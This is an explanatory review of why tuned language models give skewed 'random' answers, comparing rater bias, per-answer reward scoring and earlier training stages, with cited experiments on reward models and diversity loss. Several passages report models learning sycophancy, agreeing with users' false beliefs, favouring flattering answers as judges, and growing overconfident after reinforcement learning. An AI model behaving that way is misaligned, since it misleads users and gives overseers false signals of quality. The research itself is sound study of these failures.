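Reward models can greatly exaggerate a slight preference in their training data. When Zhou and colleagues tested the reward model trained on their four datasets, plain answers to questions about capital cities scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged answers means that more than 99% of raters would prefer the plain answer, but the raters' actual preference was mild. However, the test answers were bare openings such as "I think it's", unlike the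 full replies in the training data, so the scores may reflect the unusual inputs more than the doubt they expressed.

Later work used more natural examples. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one of these features while leaving the rest alone, showed the matched pairs to people, and compared people's choices with those of four reward models. They also looked for the same features in those models' training data.

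When only one of two answers in the training data contained jargon, the answer with jargon won 54.4% of the time, nearly the same lean as in the "heads" example. In the new matched pairs, the reward models' preferences about jargon differed from those of the majority of human judges more than half the time. Across all five features, having more of the feature was weakly negatively correlated with winning for people (−0.12) but positively correlated for a reward model (+0.36).

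With lists, however, the human judges mostly agreed with the models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested. Structured answers won 65.5% of the time in the training data, and the models preferred them in 89.5% of the matched pairs. Exaggerating a preference found in the training data is a mistake only if people don't share the stronger preference.

The case against human raters is weaker because the training data mixed human labels with labels from models, and because the people who judged the new pairs had not labelled the old ones. The data still seems to matter. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on pairs in which the exaggerated answer was rejected, the average gap between how often the models and people chose such answers fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points.

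### Why ordinary checks miss the problem

Asking raters to explain their choices may not catch bad judgements. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 online workers each compare 20 pairs of answers. For four of the pairs, Wu then showed each worker the answer they had just rejected, labelled as their choice, and asked for a reason. The workers missed 91% of the 200 switches, a failure psychologists call choice blindness, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

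In 21% of the switched cases, workers explained their choice by praising something in the answer they had rejected. One worker had picked a sound explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then defended the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate". In 34.5% of cases, the reasons fitted the worker's original choice, so some of these workers were probably writing from memory and not reading the page closely. In another 35.5%, the reasons were too vague to classify. The workers saw only one answer when they gave their reasons, while many professional rating tools keep both on the screen.

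Choice blindness shows that raters hold many of their choices loosely, but not that they all lean the same way. Another of Wu's experiments, which tested how much damage wrong labels do, doesn't show that either. Wu swapped the winner and loser in a random share of 160,800 comparisons and trained reward models on the result. The average gap in score between chosen and rejected answers halved when 16% of labels were swapped for a small reward model and 33% for a larger one. Yet the usual quality measure, the share of test pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, fell only slightly. The small model lost 0.9 percentage points of accuracy with 10% of labels swapped and 4.5 with 30%.

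Random labeling mistakes weaken a bias that raters share, just as they weaken their other preferences, but they can't create one. Suppose 90% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and someone swaps 30% of the labels at random. A's share falls to 66%, since $0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.66$. The fitted gap in score falls from 2.20 to 0.66, but A still ranks first, so accuracy on this pair doesn't change. The same swap turns a 55% vote for "heads" into 52%.

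Two of Wu's other results are closer to the problem of systematic error. One compares random swaps with swaps that Wu aimed at particular pairs. The table gives the share of test pairs on which the small reward model reversed the verdict of a model trained on the original labels:

| Labels swapped | Verdicts reversed |
|---|---|
| 10%, at random | 11% |
| 30%, at random | 20% |
| 30%, on the clearest pairs | 23% |
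| 30%, on the closest pairs | 40% |
| 50%, at random | 44% |

Consistent errors on close comparisons did almost as much harm as replacing every label with a random one. Two equally random sequences are as close as a pair can be, so an error that raters share about them affects the kind of comparison on which reward models are most easily misled.

The reward model also relied more on length, a superficial feature, when the labels carried less information about quality. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of the labels swapped at random. Neither of two fair coin sequences is better than the other, so a reward model trained on such pairs can learn only superficial features, such as the number of changes between heads and tails.

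Models used as raters have different weaknesses. Wu told 15 models that they had preferred an answer they had rejected, and nine almost never accepted the false claim. But when Wu's prompt correctly stated a model's choice and then urged the model to reconsider, the typical model switched 91% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that commercial models acting as judges preferred the more flattering of two answers roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about 50% of the time.

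Raters' working conditions might also give them a shared bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that raters distressed by the material they are rating, or by earlier work screening violent content, come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. Raters at one contractor often have the same workload, so this shift could affect many of them at once.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest ways to test their argument. If they are right, raters' preference for validating answers should grow with their exposure to disturbing material, and the effect on tuned models should be strong for requests about grief or loneliness and weak for neutral questions. Only companies with rater-level records can run the first test. So far, the argument is about what could happen. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, the numbers in the calculations are illustrative,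 and the researchers acknowledge that no one has measured the size of the effect in real systems.

### What training does with the lean

The best evidence that a reward model's bias changes a language model's behaviour concerns confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of answers, one better than the other, from a standard test set and added a stated confidence from 0 to 10 to each answer. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this number, the reward models consistently gave a higher score to the copy with the higher confidence, even when the answer was the worse one in its pair.

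Leng and colleagues then tested how training changed the effect by asking models to answer questions and state their confidence, before and after reinforcement learning. The models used a wide range of the confidence scale before reinforcement learning but mostly gave numbers near the top afterwards. Reinforcement learning generally made them more accurate, but it worsened their calibration, the match between their stated confidence and how often they were right.

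They also repeated the training with a changed reward model, trained to give higher scores to high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. On a set of school mathematics problems, this cut the calibration error of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by 6.4 points compared with ordinary training, and accuracy rose by 2.7 points. A control run with the same requests but the original reward model was less well calibrated. This is close to a proper causal test, since the reward model was the main difference between the two runs.

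The test gives less evidence about where the reward model got its preference. Leng and colleagues note that ordinary preference data rarely contains explicit confidence scores, so raters had probably not compared answers marked 9 with answers marked 2. The reward model may have treated a low score like a hedge, which would link its preference to the raters' dislike of doubt.

OpenAI had reported a related problem in 2023. The base version of GPT-4 gave probabilities to multiple-choice answers that closely matched how often those answers were right, and tuning made the match much worse. Typicality bias could cause this. If a model starts out 70% sure of an answer and raters can't tell which answer is right, the exponent of 6.7 from the earlier example makes it 99.7% sure. But OpenAI compared the model before and after all of its tuning, so the comparison does not isolate the raters' effect.

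More recent research on sycophancy traces the path from biased labels to rewards in theory, and from rewards to behaviour in experiments. Earlier studies had found that models often flatter users more after preference training, but could not show whether the reward, the training algorithm or both were responsible. Shapira and colleagues worked out mathematically when a bias in raters' choices gives agreeable answers a higher reward. In experiments with several models and datasets, they then found that rewards often favoured answers that agreed with a user's false belief. The difference in reward changed the model's behaviour in every set-up, and its direction predicted the direction of the change.

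In their theory, when training pushes only gently towards high scores, a trait becomes more common if answers with it score better on average. When training pushes hard, a few answers with extreme scores can matter more than the average. A reward model that usually gives higher scores to answers that correct the user could still produce a flatterer if a handful of flattering answers scored exceptionally well. Similarly, one coin-flip sequence with an unusually high score might come to dominate a model's output, which would look like the fixed opening that Llama 3 gave to almost all its sequences.

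If raters were the whole cause of repetitive answers, variety should start to fall when preference training begins. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study that fits this, in which instruction tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites another in which some model families lost most of their variety during instruction tuning, before any rater had compared two answers. The same paper cites a 2024 experiment in which RLHF made summaries less varied but did not meaningfully change variety in instruction following.

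### The missing experiment on random sequences

The psychological experiments show that people prefer sequences that alternate too much. The experiments on reward models show that small biases in preference data can grow. It is plausible that the bias toward alternation has grown in this way, but this is an inference.

Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty. They could ask people to compare real coin sequences with ones that alternate more, train a reward model on the choices, tune a language model with it, and measure the alternation rate before and after. Letting a second group of raters mark ties would show how much of the bias comes from forcing a choice. Repeating the test with ordinary preference data would also help. Few people ask a chatbot for coin flips, so any effect on coin flips would have to spread from judgements about other things.

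Until someone does this, the main evidence is the imperfect match between the models' errors and the raters' tastes. A reward model that had learned people's taste accurately would pull a language model towards an alternation rate of about 60%, but most of the tuned models that Van Koevering and Kleinberg tested were nearer 70%. The reward models could have learned a cruder rule, that more alternation is better. Bharadwaj and colleagues similarly found that reward models preferred jargon more strongly than people did.

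Llama 3 alternated between heads and tails too often when it put spaces between its flips and too rarely when it left them out. Raters would presumably judge "H T H H T" and "HTHHT" alike, so their preferences alone can't explain the difference.

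## The view that scoring one answer at a time is the fault

A second explanation is that the fault lies in scoring one answer at a time. The reward model has no information about how often the language model gives an answer, so "7" gets the same score whether the language model says it in a tenth of its replies or in all of them. On this view, training does not reward the language model for varying its answers, however good the raters are.

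The discussion under *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a 2023 post from the AI company Conjecture, mentions an extreme case that Paul Christiano reported from OpenAI. Researchers had trained a model too hard on a reward for cheerful text, and its stories all ended up at a wedding party. Any one of those stories might deserve a high score for cheerfulness, but only someone who reads several will see the problem. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an online essay, argues that the loss of variety persists because tuning makes the typical answer much better, while the loss is visible only across a large collection of answers.

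### Why a score for one answer cannot call for a fair coin

Suppose a model says "heads" with probability $p$, and the two answers have scores $r_H$ and $r_T$. Its average score is

$$J(p) = p\,r_H + (1-p)\,r_T = r_T + p\,(r_H - r_T)$$

The expected score is a straight line in $p$, the probability that the model says "heads". The model therefore does best by always giving whichever answer scores higher. If the scores are equal, a model that always says "heads" does exactly as well as one that says each answer half the time. No pair of scores makes an even split better than both fixed answers. The same holds for any number of answers, because a weighted average cannot exceed the largest value in it.

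A KL penalty bends the line, so there is now a single best value of $p$. But the starting model decides where it lies. When the scores are equal, the factor $e^{r/\lambda}$ in the formula for the ideal tuned model is the same for both answers and cancels, which leaves

$$\pi^*(y) = \pi_0(y)$$

A model that began at 85% heads therefore stays at 85%, whatever the penalty weight or number of labels. Its raters have made no mistake, since "heads" and "tails" are equally good answers, but the model's coin flips are still biased.

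To bring this model's rate of "heads" down from 85% to 50%, "tails" would need to score higher than "heads" by $\lambda \ln(0.85/0.15)$. With a penalty weight of $\lambda = 0.1$, the gap is 0.17, which a reward model would learn if 54% of raters preferred "tails". Raters would have to mistakenly favor "tails" by an amount that depends on how often the starting model says "heads", which they can't see from one answer.

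Learning equal scores from forced choices also takes many votes. Suppose a model starts at 50% "heads" and a developer wants it to end between 45% and 55%. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the share of votes for "heads" must be within about half a percentage point of 50%. Even if every rater chooses at random, the developer needs about 38,000 votes on this one pair to have a 95% chance of getting a share that close. With a penalty weight of 1, the developer needs about 400. Letting raters record a tie avoids the need for most of these votes, because a tie adds no random imbalance between the two answers.

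### Uncertain facts and random choices

Training favours one fixed answer, which is good for most requests. If a user asks whether a claim is true and the evidence makes it 80% likely, the best reply is always "probably". A model that answered "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time would give different users opposite answers. It would also be right only 68% of the time, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, whereas a model that always answered "yes" would be right 80% of the time.

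A model that is unsure of a fact can say "probably" or state the odds. Neither helps when a user asks it to flip a coin, because its replies then have to vary from one request to the next to reflect the uncertainty. A reward model treats the two requests alike because it scores one short answer in each case.

Training a model on questions that have a best answer may make it worse at giving random answers. Raters judge far more questions of the first kind than requests for random answers, and a model can do well on many of them through one general change, making its most likely answer even more likely. If training multiplies the log-odds between answers by five, an answer that the model gave 80% of the time now appears 99.9% of the time. A model that said "heads" 55% of the time now says it 73% of the time, even if no rater ever judged a coin flip. This would explain how training could distort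 random answers when raters seldom see requests for them, which the argument that raters are at fault leaves unexplained.

Scoring one answer at a time can't fully explain the lack of variety, though. If tuning sharpened all probabilities equally, users could undo it by raising the temperature. But in Van Koevering and Kleinberg's tests, a high temperature spoiled many replies without removing Llama 3's preference for "heads". So the sharpening is probably uneven, and strongest on some of the choices where users might want variety.

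### Showing raters several answers at once

An obvious repair is to show raters several separate replies to the same request and ask which set is better. Ten replies of "heads" would stand out at once, as would ten copies of one joke. The mathematics changes as well. Suppose two independent replies earn a point if they differ. The average reward is then

$$2p(1-p)$$

which is zero for a fixed answer and highest when $p$ is 50%. (Code can apply the same idea to a group of answers, as the section on training towards a stated distribution explains.)

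But if the developer asks people which set looks more random, they will again prefer sets that switch too often between heads and tails. How much this matters depends on whether the model has access to its earlier answers. If it writes ten flips in one reply, it can alternate on purpose, and these raters will teach it to. If it gives each flip in an independent reply, it can't coordinate them, and the best way to please these raters is to say "heads" half the time, so their mistake is harmless for a fair coin.

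That luck holds only in some cases. If a user wants a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, raters who prefer an even mix of heads and tails will pull the model back towards 50%. Raters who think 7 looks more random than 1 or 10 will favour sets with too many 7s, whether or not the replies are independent.

Small sets also carry little information. Suppose raters compare ten flips of a fair coin with ten flips of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. If they are careful and always choose the more evenly balanced set, they will choose the fair coin's set 42% of the time and the other set 31% of the time, with ties making up the rest. The votes correctly favor the fair coin, but the developer would need a lot of them, and each one requires reading 20 replies instead of two.

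Raters can arguably already judge a batch under the ordinary method if the user asks for a list. The reward for a list of ten numbers can depend on how often each number appears. This fits West and Potts's results fairly well. Per-answer scoring could explain why their tuned models gave such repetitive single answers, and the raters' ideas about chance could explain why the same models avoided repeats within lists.

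But the list then becomes the single answer, so the proof applies to whole lists. A model can get the best possible score by giving every user the same good-looking list. Something like this seems to have happened in Żatuchin's lottery test, where some models repeatedly gave the same six numbers.

### Matching the raters' proportions

The reward can be made to depend on how often an answer appears by scoring answers in batches, or by changing the penalty and keeping the scores as they are. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, start from questions of taste, where they want a model's answers to reflect the split among people. If 70% of people prefer apples to oranges, the model should favour apples 70% of the time.

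Xiao and colleagues show that ordinary training misses this goal even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, because the KL penalty carries over the starting model's biases. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer B to answer A, but the starting model gives A 99% of the time. With a penalty weight of 1, the tuned model still gives A 98.5% of the time, so the majority's favourite almost never appears. They call the extreme form preference collapse, in which training virtually disregards a minority's preferences. Replacing the KL penalty with related measures of distance from the starting model doesn't help.

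They sampled pairs of answers from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, to see how often the conditions for collapse arise. The starting models usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward models' preferences were much more evenly spread. Differences in length may account for much of the starting models' imbalance. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long answer is usually far less likely than a short one. The finding is therefore less worrying for coin flips, where both answers are one word long.

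Their remedy drops the starting model from the penalty and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y) - \ln \pi(y)]$$

The second term is a bonus that grows as an answer becomes rarer, so it supplies the information about frequency that a per-answer score lacks. For a coin flip, the best $p$ is the one at which "heads" and "tails" earn the same total:

$$r_H - \ln p = r_T - \ln(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{p}{1-p} = e^{r_H - r_T}$$

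Equal scores now give 50%, even if the model started at 85%. If 55% of raters prefer "heads", the model outputs "heads" 55% of the time. Copying the raters' shared bias is better than magnifying it, but the result still isn't the 50% of a fair coin. Xiao and colleagues prove that no other penalty of this general form makes the model match the raters' preferences, apart from versions with added terms that don't affect the optimum.

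The method failed badly when applied directly to language, because nearly all possible strings of tokens are gibberish and a bonus for rare answers rewards them. On OPT-1.3B, perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, was above 2,300, compared with about 7 after ordinary training. Xiao and colleagues therefore restricted the bonus to answers to which the starting model assigns a reasonably high probability, and kept a KL-style penalty for the others.

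With that change, the gap between the language model's preferences and the reward model's shrank by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. This is an improvement on their own measure, but it isn't clear that the answers became more varied. In the Llama run that produced the 29% figure, entropy, their measure of diversity, fell from 1.05 to 0.79, and the answers more than doubled in length. They didn't test requests for random answers.

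Xiao and colleagues want to use matching only where there is no single correct answer, so the method needs a way to tell an uncertain fact from a free choice.

### Preferences as a game

Another group of researchers does not use scores at all. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the usual formulas force preferences to be transitive, so if A beats B and B beats C, A must beat C. Real preferences can be circular. For example, if a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B, each rater is consistent. Yet two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

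*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proposes training a model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then using it to judge a game in which two players each choose an answer and the preferred answer wins. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching. According to *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), no competing policy can exploit the result. In practice, the language model plays against a blend of its current and original versions.

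How well an answer does in this game depends on the opponent's answers, so mixing answers can work better than always giving the same one. In the example with three answers, a player who always gives A loses two-thirds of the time to one who always gives C, and the equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time. The Bradley–Terry model would assign all three the same score, and ordinary training would then leave the starting model's proportions unchanged. According to *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026), the developers of the Nash method consider this greater diversity one of its advantages.

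Unfortunately, a coin flip has no such circle. If raters are indifferent between "heads" and "tails", every strategy wins half the time, so a player who always says "heads" is also at equilibrium. Adding a KL penalty makes the starting model the only equilibrium, and 85% stays 85%. If 55% of raters prefer "heads" and there is no penalty, a player who says "heads" with probability $p$ against an opponent who says it with probability $q$ wins with probability

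$$0.5 + 0.05\,(p - q)$$

The best choice of $p$ is 1, whatever the opponent does. Game-based learning can therefore preserve variety where people's tastes conflict in certain ways, but it doesn't make a model a better source of random numbers.

### Whether equal scores preserve a varied model

The best defence of ordinary training is that equal scores at least do no harm. They leave a fair model at 50%, by the same algebra that leaves a biased one at 85%. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* makes a broader version of this argument, as part of a dispute over one model's tendency to pick the number 97. It argues that the KL penalty limits how much less varied a tuned model's answers can be than the original model's. The post concedes that this limit may be too loose to matter.

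The KL penalty is very weak for one-word answers. A model that goes from a fair coin to always saying "heads" has a KL divergence of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, from its starting point. With a penalty weight of 0.1, this lowers its reward by 0.07 points, so even a small error in the scores can outweigh the penalty.

The defence also assumes that training follows the ideal formula. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, prove that an ideal update preserves the relative probabilities of equally rewarded answers. But real updates use a limited random sample of answers. Suppose a model that says "heads" 50% of the time gets a reward of 1 for every answer. The update might move it to 60% if "heads" comes up more often in the sample, or to 40% if "tails" does. The average is still 50%, but either result is less varied than a fair coin,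 and the next round of training starts from that result.

Huang and colleagues show that under certain conditions this drift reduces entropy on average, although any one update can raise it. Their theory predicts that average entropy will fall even if every answer gets a reward of −1. That reward penalises common answers most often, which ought to spread the probabilities out, but the updates are just as noisy and should cause rare but large drops in entropy. Their experiments showed such drops.

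The drift depends on the algorithm. Under GRPO, a group of answers with exactly equal scores produces no reward signal, so the scores add no noise to training. But a reward model rarely gives two different texts exactly the same score, and GRPO's rescaling magnifies small differences. Even without drift, equal scores can preserve only the variety that the model still has when preference training begins.

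## The view that earlier training is the cause, and the evidence stage by stage

A third explanation for biased random answers is that they come mostly from pretraining and instruction tuning, the stages that determine how varied a model's answers are when preference training begins. On this view, the base model picks up favourite answers from human writing, instruction tuning teaches it to commit to one of them, and preference training at most completes the process. Researchers can test this fairly directly, because some developers release a copy of the model after each stage.

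### The dispute over 97

The debate began with a mistake about how OpenAI had trained one model. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) compared text-davinci-002, a tuned model, with davinci, an older base model. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. With other wordings, the tuned model's most likely answer was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of roughly 10% to 70%. When the prompt said the number came from a fair die, the tuned model favoured the highest number.

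The post's author originally blamed RLHF in the title, then added a correction after learning that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* explains that OpenAI had fine-tuned that model on answers written by people and on highly scored answers written by models. OpenAI trained its successor, text-davinci-003, using reinforcement learning with a reward model.

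The correction does not rule out the raters as the source of the preference for 97. OpenAI kept only model-written answers that raters had scored 7 out of 7, which is a kind of preference feedback. This selection multiplies each answer's share by its chance of getting full marks, so if raters score 97 and 43 alike, the ratio between them stays the same as in the samples. The preference could have come from the raters or from the models that wrote the samples, most of which OpenAI had already tuned. It could also be a side effect of fine-tuning on other kinds of request.

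In 2023 *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* tried the original prompt on text-davinci-003 and found that the fixation on 97 was gone. Across four prompts, the base model's number choices were not consistently more varied than those of the tuned models. The post concluded that something in text-davinci-002's fine-tuning probably caused the fixation, and that there was no strong reason to expect reinforcement learning to cause more mode collapse than fine-tuning.

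Commenters pointed out that both tuned models descended from code-davinci-002, not davinci, so the post's comparison used the wrong base model and had to be redone. The same error weakens the 2022 post's observation that the tuned model's ranking of numbers was unrelated to the base model's. One commenter argued that variety in the next word is a poor measure, since even OpenAI's wedding-party stories might have scored well on it. The same commenter had written a lot of poetry with these models and found text-davinci-003 the least varied.

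The choice of prompts was another weakness. Two of the four imitated a Python session or a command line, and the 2022 post had already found that a simulated Python session made even text-davinci-002's numbers fairly uniform. The dispute showed that a model can come to strongly favor one number without reinforcement learning. It could not show which training stage usually distorts a model's choices most, because OpenAI had published neither the data nor the intermediate models.

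### Distance from the target after each stage

Jang, Kim and Lee had better evidence in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, the July 2026 study in which GPT-4o picked 42 in 78% of requests. They also gave the model explicit targets, such as answering A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. It answered A in all 200 requests, and when they swapped the percentages, it answered B in all 200.

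GPT-4o had evidently used the percentages only to find the more likely answer. Its odds in favour of A were about 665 to 1 without the instruction and about 2.5 million to 1 with it. A user would need a temperature of about 17 to undo a gap that large, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

To find out where this behaviour comes from, Jang and colleagues compared three small tuned models with their base models on five targets: a fair coin, a 70/30 choice and three distributions over the numbers 1 to 5. The table gives the average total variation distance between each target and 200 answers. A perfect random source would score about 0.04, because 200 draws rarely match a target exactly.

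| Model family | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

On the fair coin, Llama's distance rose from 0.05 to 0.41 after tuning, meaning its more common side went from 55% of flips to 91%. But tuning improved Llama on the 70/30 choice, where its distance fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Even before tuning, all three models failed on the two uneven distributions over five numbers.

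Mistral is the most important case for the argument about raters, because its distance from the target more than doubled even though, according to its public description, it was tuned only with instruction tuning and had no RLHF stage.

The researchers then followed OLMo-2, a model whose developers released a copy after every stage:

| Stage of OLMo-2 | Distance from target | Increase |
|---|---|---|
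| Base model | 0.236 | |
| After instruction tuning | 0.321 | 0.085 |
| After DPO on preference pairs | 0.411 | 0.090 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 0.442 | 0.031 |

About two-fifths of the total increase came before any preference training, and slightly more came from DPO. The stages ranked in the same order in a second run. But each stage starts from the model produced by the previous one, so these figures do not show how DPO would affect a model that had skipped instruction tuning.

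The Qwen results suggest that instruction tuning had this effect, rather than additional training of any kind. Qwen's developers trained one copy of the base model on trillions more tokens, mostly to improve its programming, without teaching it to follow instructions. That copy scored 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203 (lower is better), while the instruction-tuned copy scored 0.540.

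The comparison between base and tuned models has a flaw, because the base models saw three worked examples before each request and the tuned models saw none. Another experiment removed this difference. Jang and colleagues subtracted the base model's weights from the tuned model's, multiplied the result by a fraction $\alpha$, and added it back to the base model:

$$\theta_\alpha = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

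Every version received the same three examples. Qwen's distance rose steadily from 0.198 at $\alpha = 0$ to 0.291 at 0.5 and 0.459 at 1. It reached 0.519 at 1.25, which exaggerates the tuning beyond the released model. The worked examples therefore account for less than a quarter of the original gap. OLMo-2's instruction-tuning update had a similar effect, though applying the first quarter of it made no difference.

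### Why instruction tuning could narrow random answers

The loss used in instruction tuning gives no reason to expect a model to be biased towards one answer. It has the same form as the loss used to fit scores to raters' votes, and it is lowest when the model's answers match the proportions in the data. If the answer was "heads" in half the examples and "tails" in the other half, the model would learn to give each answer half the time.

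The cause is probably the data. Most instruction datasets pair each request with a single answer, so they never show that answers to the same request can vary. As in preference training, a model may learn from thousands of such examples to commit to one answer even when the user wants a random one. Other tuned models also write many of the example answers, and those models may already produce a narrow range of answers.

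*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) provides evidence that the data matters. The study followed two versions of Olmo 3, a later OLMo model, through instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on different data. The Think version learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other models. The Instruct version started from the instruction-tuned Think model and trained on 2.2 million more examples from a wider range of sources. A third group of models, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

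The researchers collected 16 answers to each request in 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics and stories, and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. (The commenter on the 97 dispute had suggested a measure of this kind.) The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety:

| | Instruction tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
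| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In the Think version, almost all the loss of variety seems to come from instruction tuning. In the Instruct version, DPO also did considerable damage. The broader data used in that version's instruction tuning even restored some variety, reducing the loss from 62% in the starting model to 38%. Such differences between versions may explain why earlier studies disagreed about which stage is at fault.

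The RL-Zero result can be reconciled with the argument about scoring one answer at a time. These models also received a separate score for each answer and still kept most of their variety, but their rewards put little pressure on them to change on many of the tasks. None of the rewards concerned creative writing, for example, and judges preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. Where a reward did apply, it could narrow the answers sharply. On a set of school mathematics problems, the reinforcement learning used to train the Instruct version removed an amount of variety equal to 37% of the base model's.

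Losing variety can also be an improvement. On one programming test, more than 90% of the lost variety came from eliminating wrong programs. The study shows when in training answers in general become alike, but none of its 15 tasks asked for a random answer, so it doesn't show when a model learns to prefer 7.

### Knowing the odds without following them

Tuned models can still describe a fair distribution. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to state the probabilities or to list 20 answers that matched the target distribution, its average distance from the target was 0.03. When they asked for one answer at a time, the distance never fell below 0.43 across eight prompts, which included warnings about the model's bias and worked examples.

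In one of those prompts, GPT-4o had to pick a random number between 0 and 1 and then convert it into an answer, as a computer program would. For the 70/30 choice, any number up to 0.7 meant A. GPT-4o followed the rule correctly every time, but its supposedly random numbers all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A. For an even choice among five numbers, it converted its pick correctly in only 37.5% of cases.

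Models describe chance correctly, at least for these simple targets. This is evidence against the version of the argument about raters in which training gives models people's false beliefs about chance, because models with those beliefs should also describe chance wrongly. It is not evidence against typicality bias, which only requires raters to like familiar text.

The lists are less random than their totals suggest. GPT-4o wrote its 20 flips in almost the same order every time, switching between heads and tails at about three-quarters of the steps. In its lists for an uneven choice among five numbers, it grouped equal values together. The human taste for alternation could explain the coin lists, but raters with that taste would hardly teach a model to group equal values. A simpler explanation for both patterns is that GPT-4o was counting out the right number of each value, and alternating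 heads and tails is an easy way to do that for a fair coin.

### Where human-like judging errors enter

Research on other cognitive biases first pointed to tuning as the cause, and later to pretraining. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) tested models for three human errors, including the certainty effect, the tendency to overvalue a sure thing. Many people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second choice divides both chances in the first by four, so a consistent person would choose the same prize both times.

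The researchers scored each model by how much more often it chose the smaller prize when that prize was certain. The base model davinci scored 0.00, text-davinci-002 scored 0.24, and text-davinci-003 scored 0.67. The bias seems to appear with fine-tuning and grow with reinforcement learning, although OpenAI may have changed other things between the models. Mistral's score rose from 0.03 to 0.29 with instruction tuning alone.

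But when Mistral's base model was first shown a few unrelated choices, such as one between a white and a black shirt, its score jumped to 0.31. It apparently had the bias already and needed only examples of the format. The other base models' scores stayed low even with the same examples.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining and finetuning by swapping instruction data between models. They finetuned two base models, OLMo and T5, on their own instruction data and on each other's, using three random seeds for each combination. They then measured 32 biases in every resulting model and checked whether models with similar biases shared a base model or shared instruction data.

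Sharing a base model mattered more than sharing instruction data. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means no grouping, sorting by base model scored 0.104 and sorting by instruction data scored 0.028. Both groupings were loose, and only the first was statistically significant. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so their training text may not be the only cause of the difference between them. The experiment did not include a preference stage.

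These two studies are compatible. Pretraining can determine which way a model leans while tuning determines how strongly the lean shows.

Pretraining can also influence the reward model. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and it keeps some of that model's preferences, as *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows. When reward models scored every possible one-word answer to a question about the greatest thing ever, those based on Google's Gemma tended to favour words such as "love", while those based on Llama gave more weight to words such as "freedom".

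The researchers trained their own pairs of reward models on identical preference data to see whether the gap would disappear. With about 77,000 comparisons, it narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and reward models based on Qwen still differed from the others.

Christian and colleagues did not test coin flips, but if raters are evenly split between "heads" and "tails", their votes would not correct a preference that the reward model inherited. The tuned model could then receive the same pretraining bias twice, once from its own starting point and once from its reward.

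### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations make different predictions about when the bias appears, which way it leans, and whether it needs raters:

| | Raters' preferences | Scoring one answer at a time | Earlier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it appears | During preference training | During preference training or other reinforcement learning | In the base model or during instruction tuning |
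| Which answers it favours | Those that people like | Those already ahead, or ahead by chance | Those common in the training text |
| Without raters | It should not appear | It can appear with any reward | It should appear |

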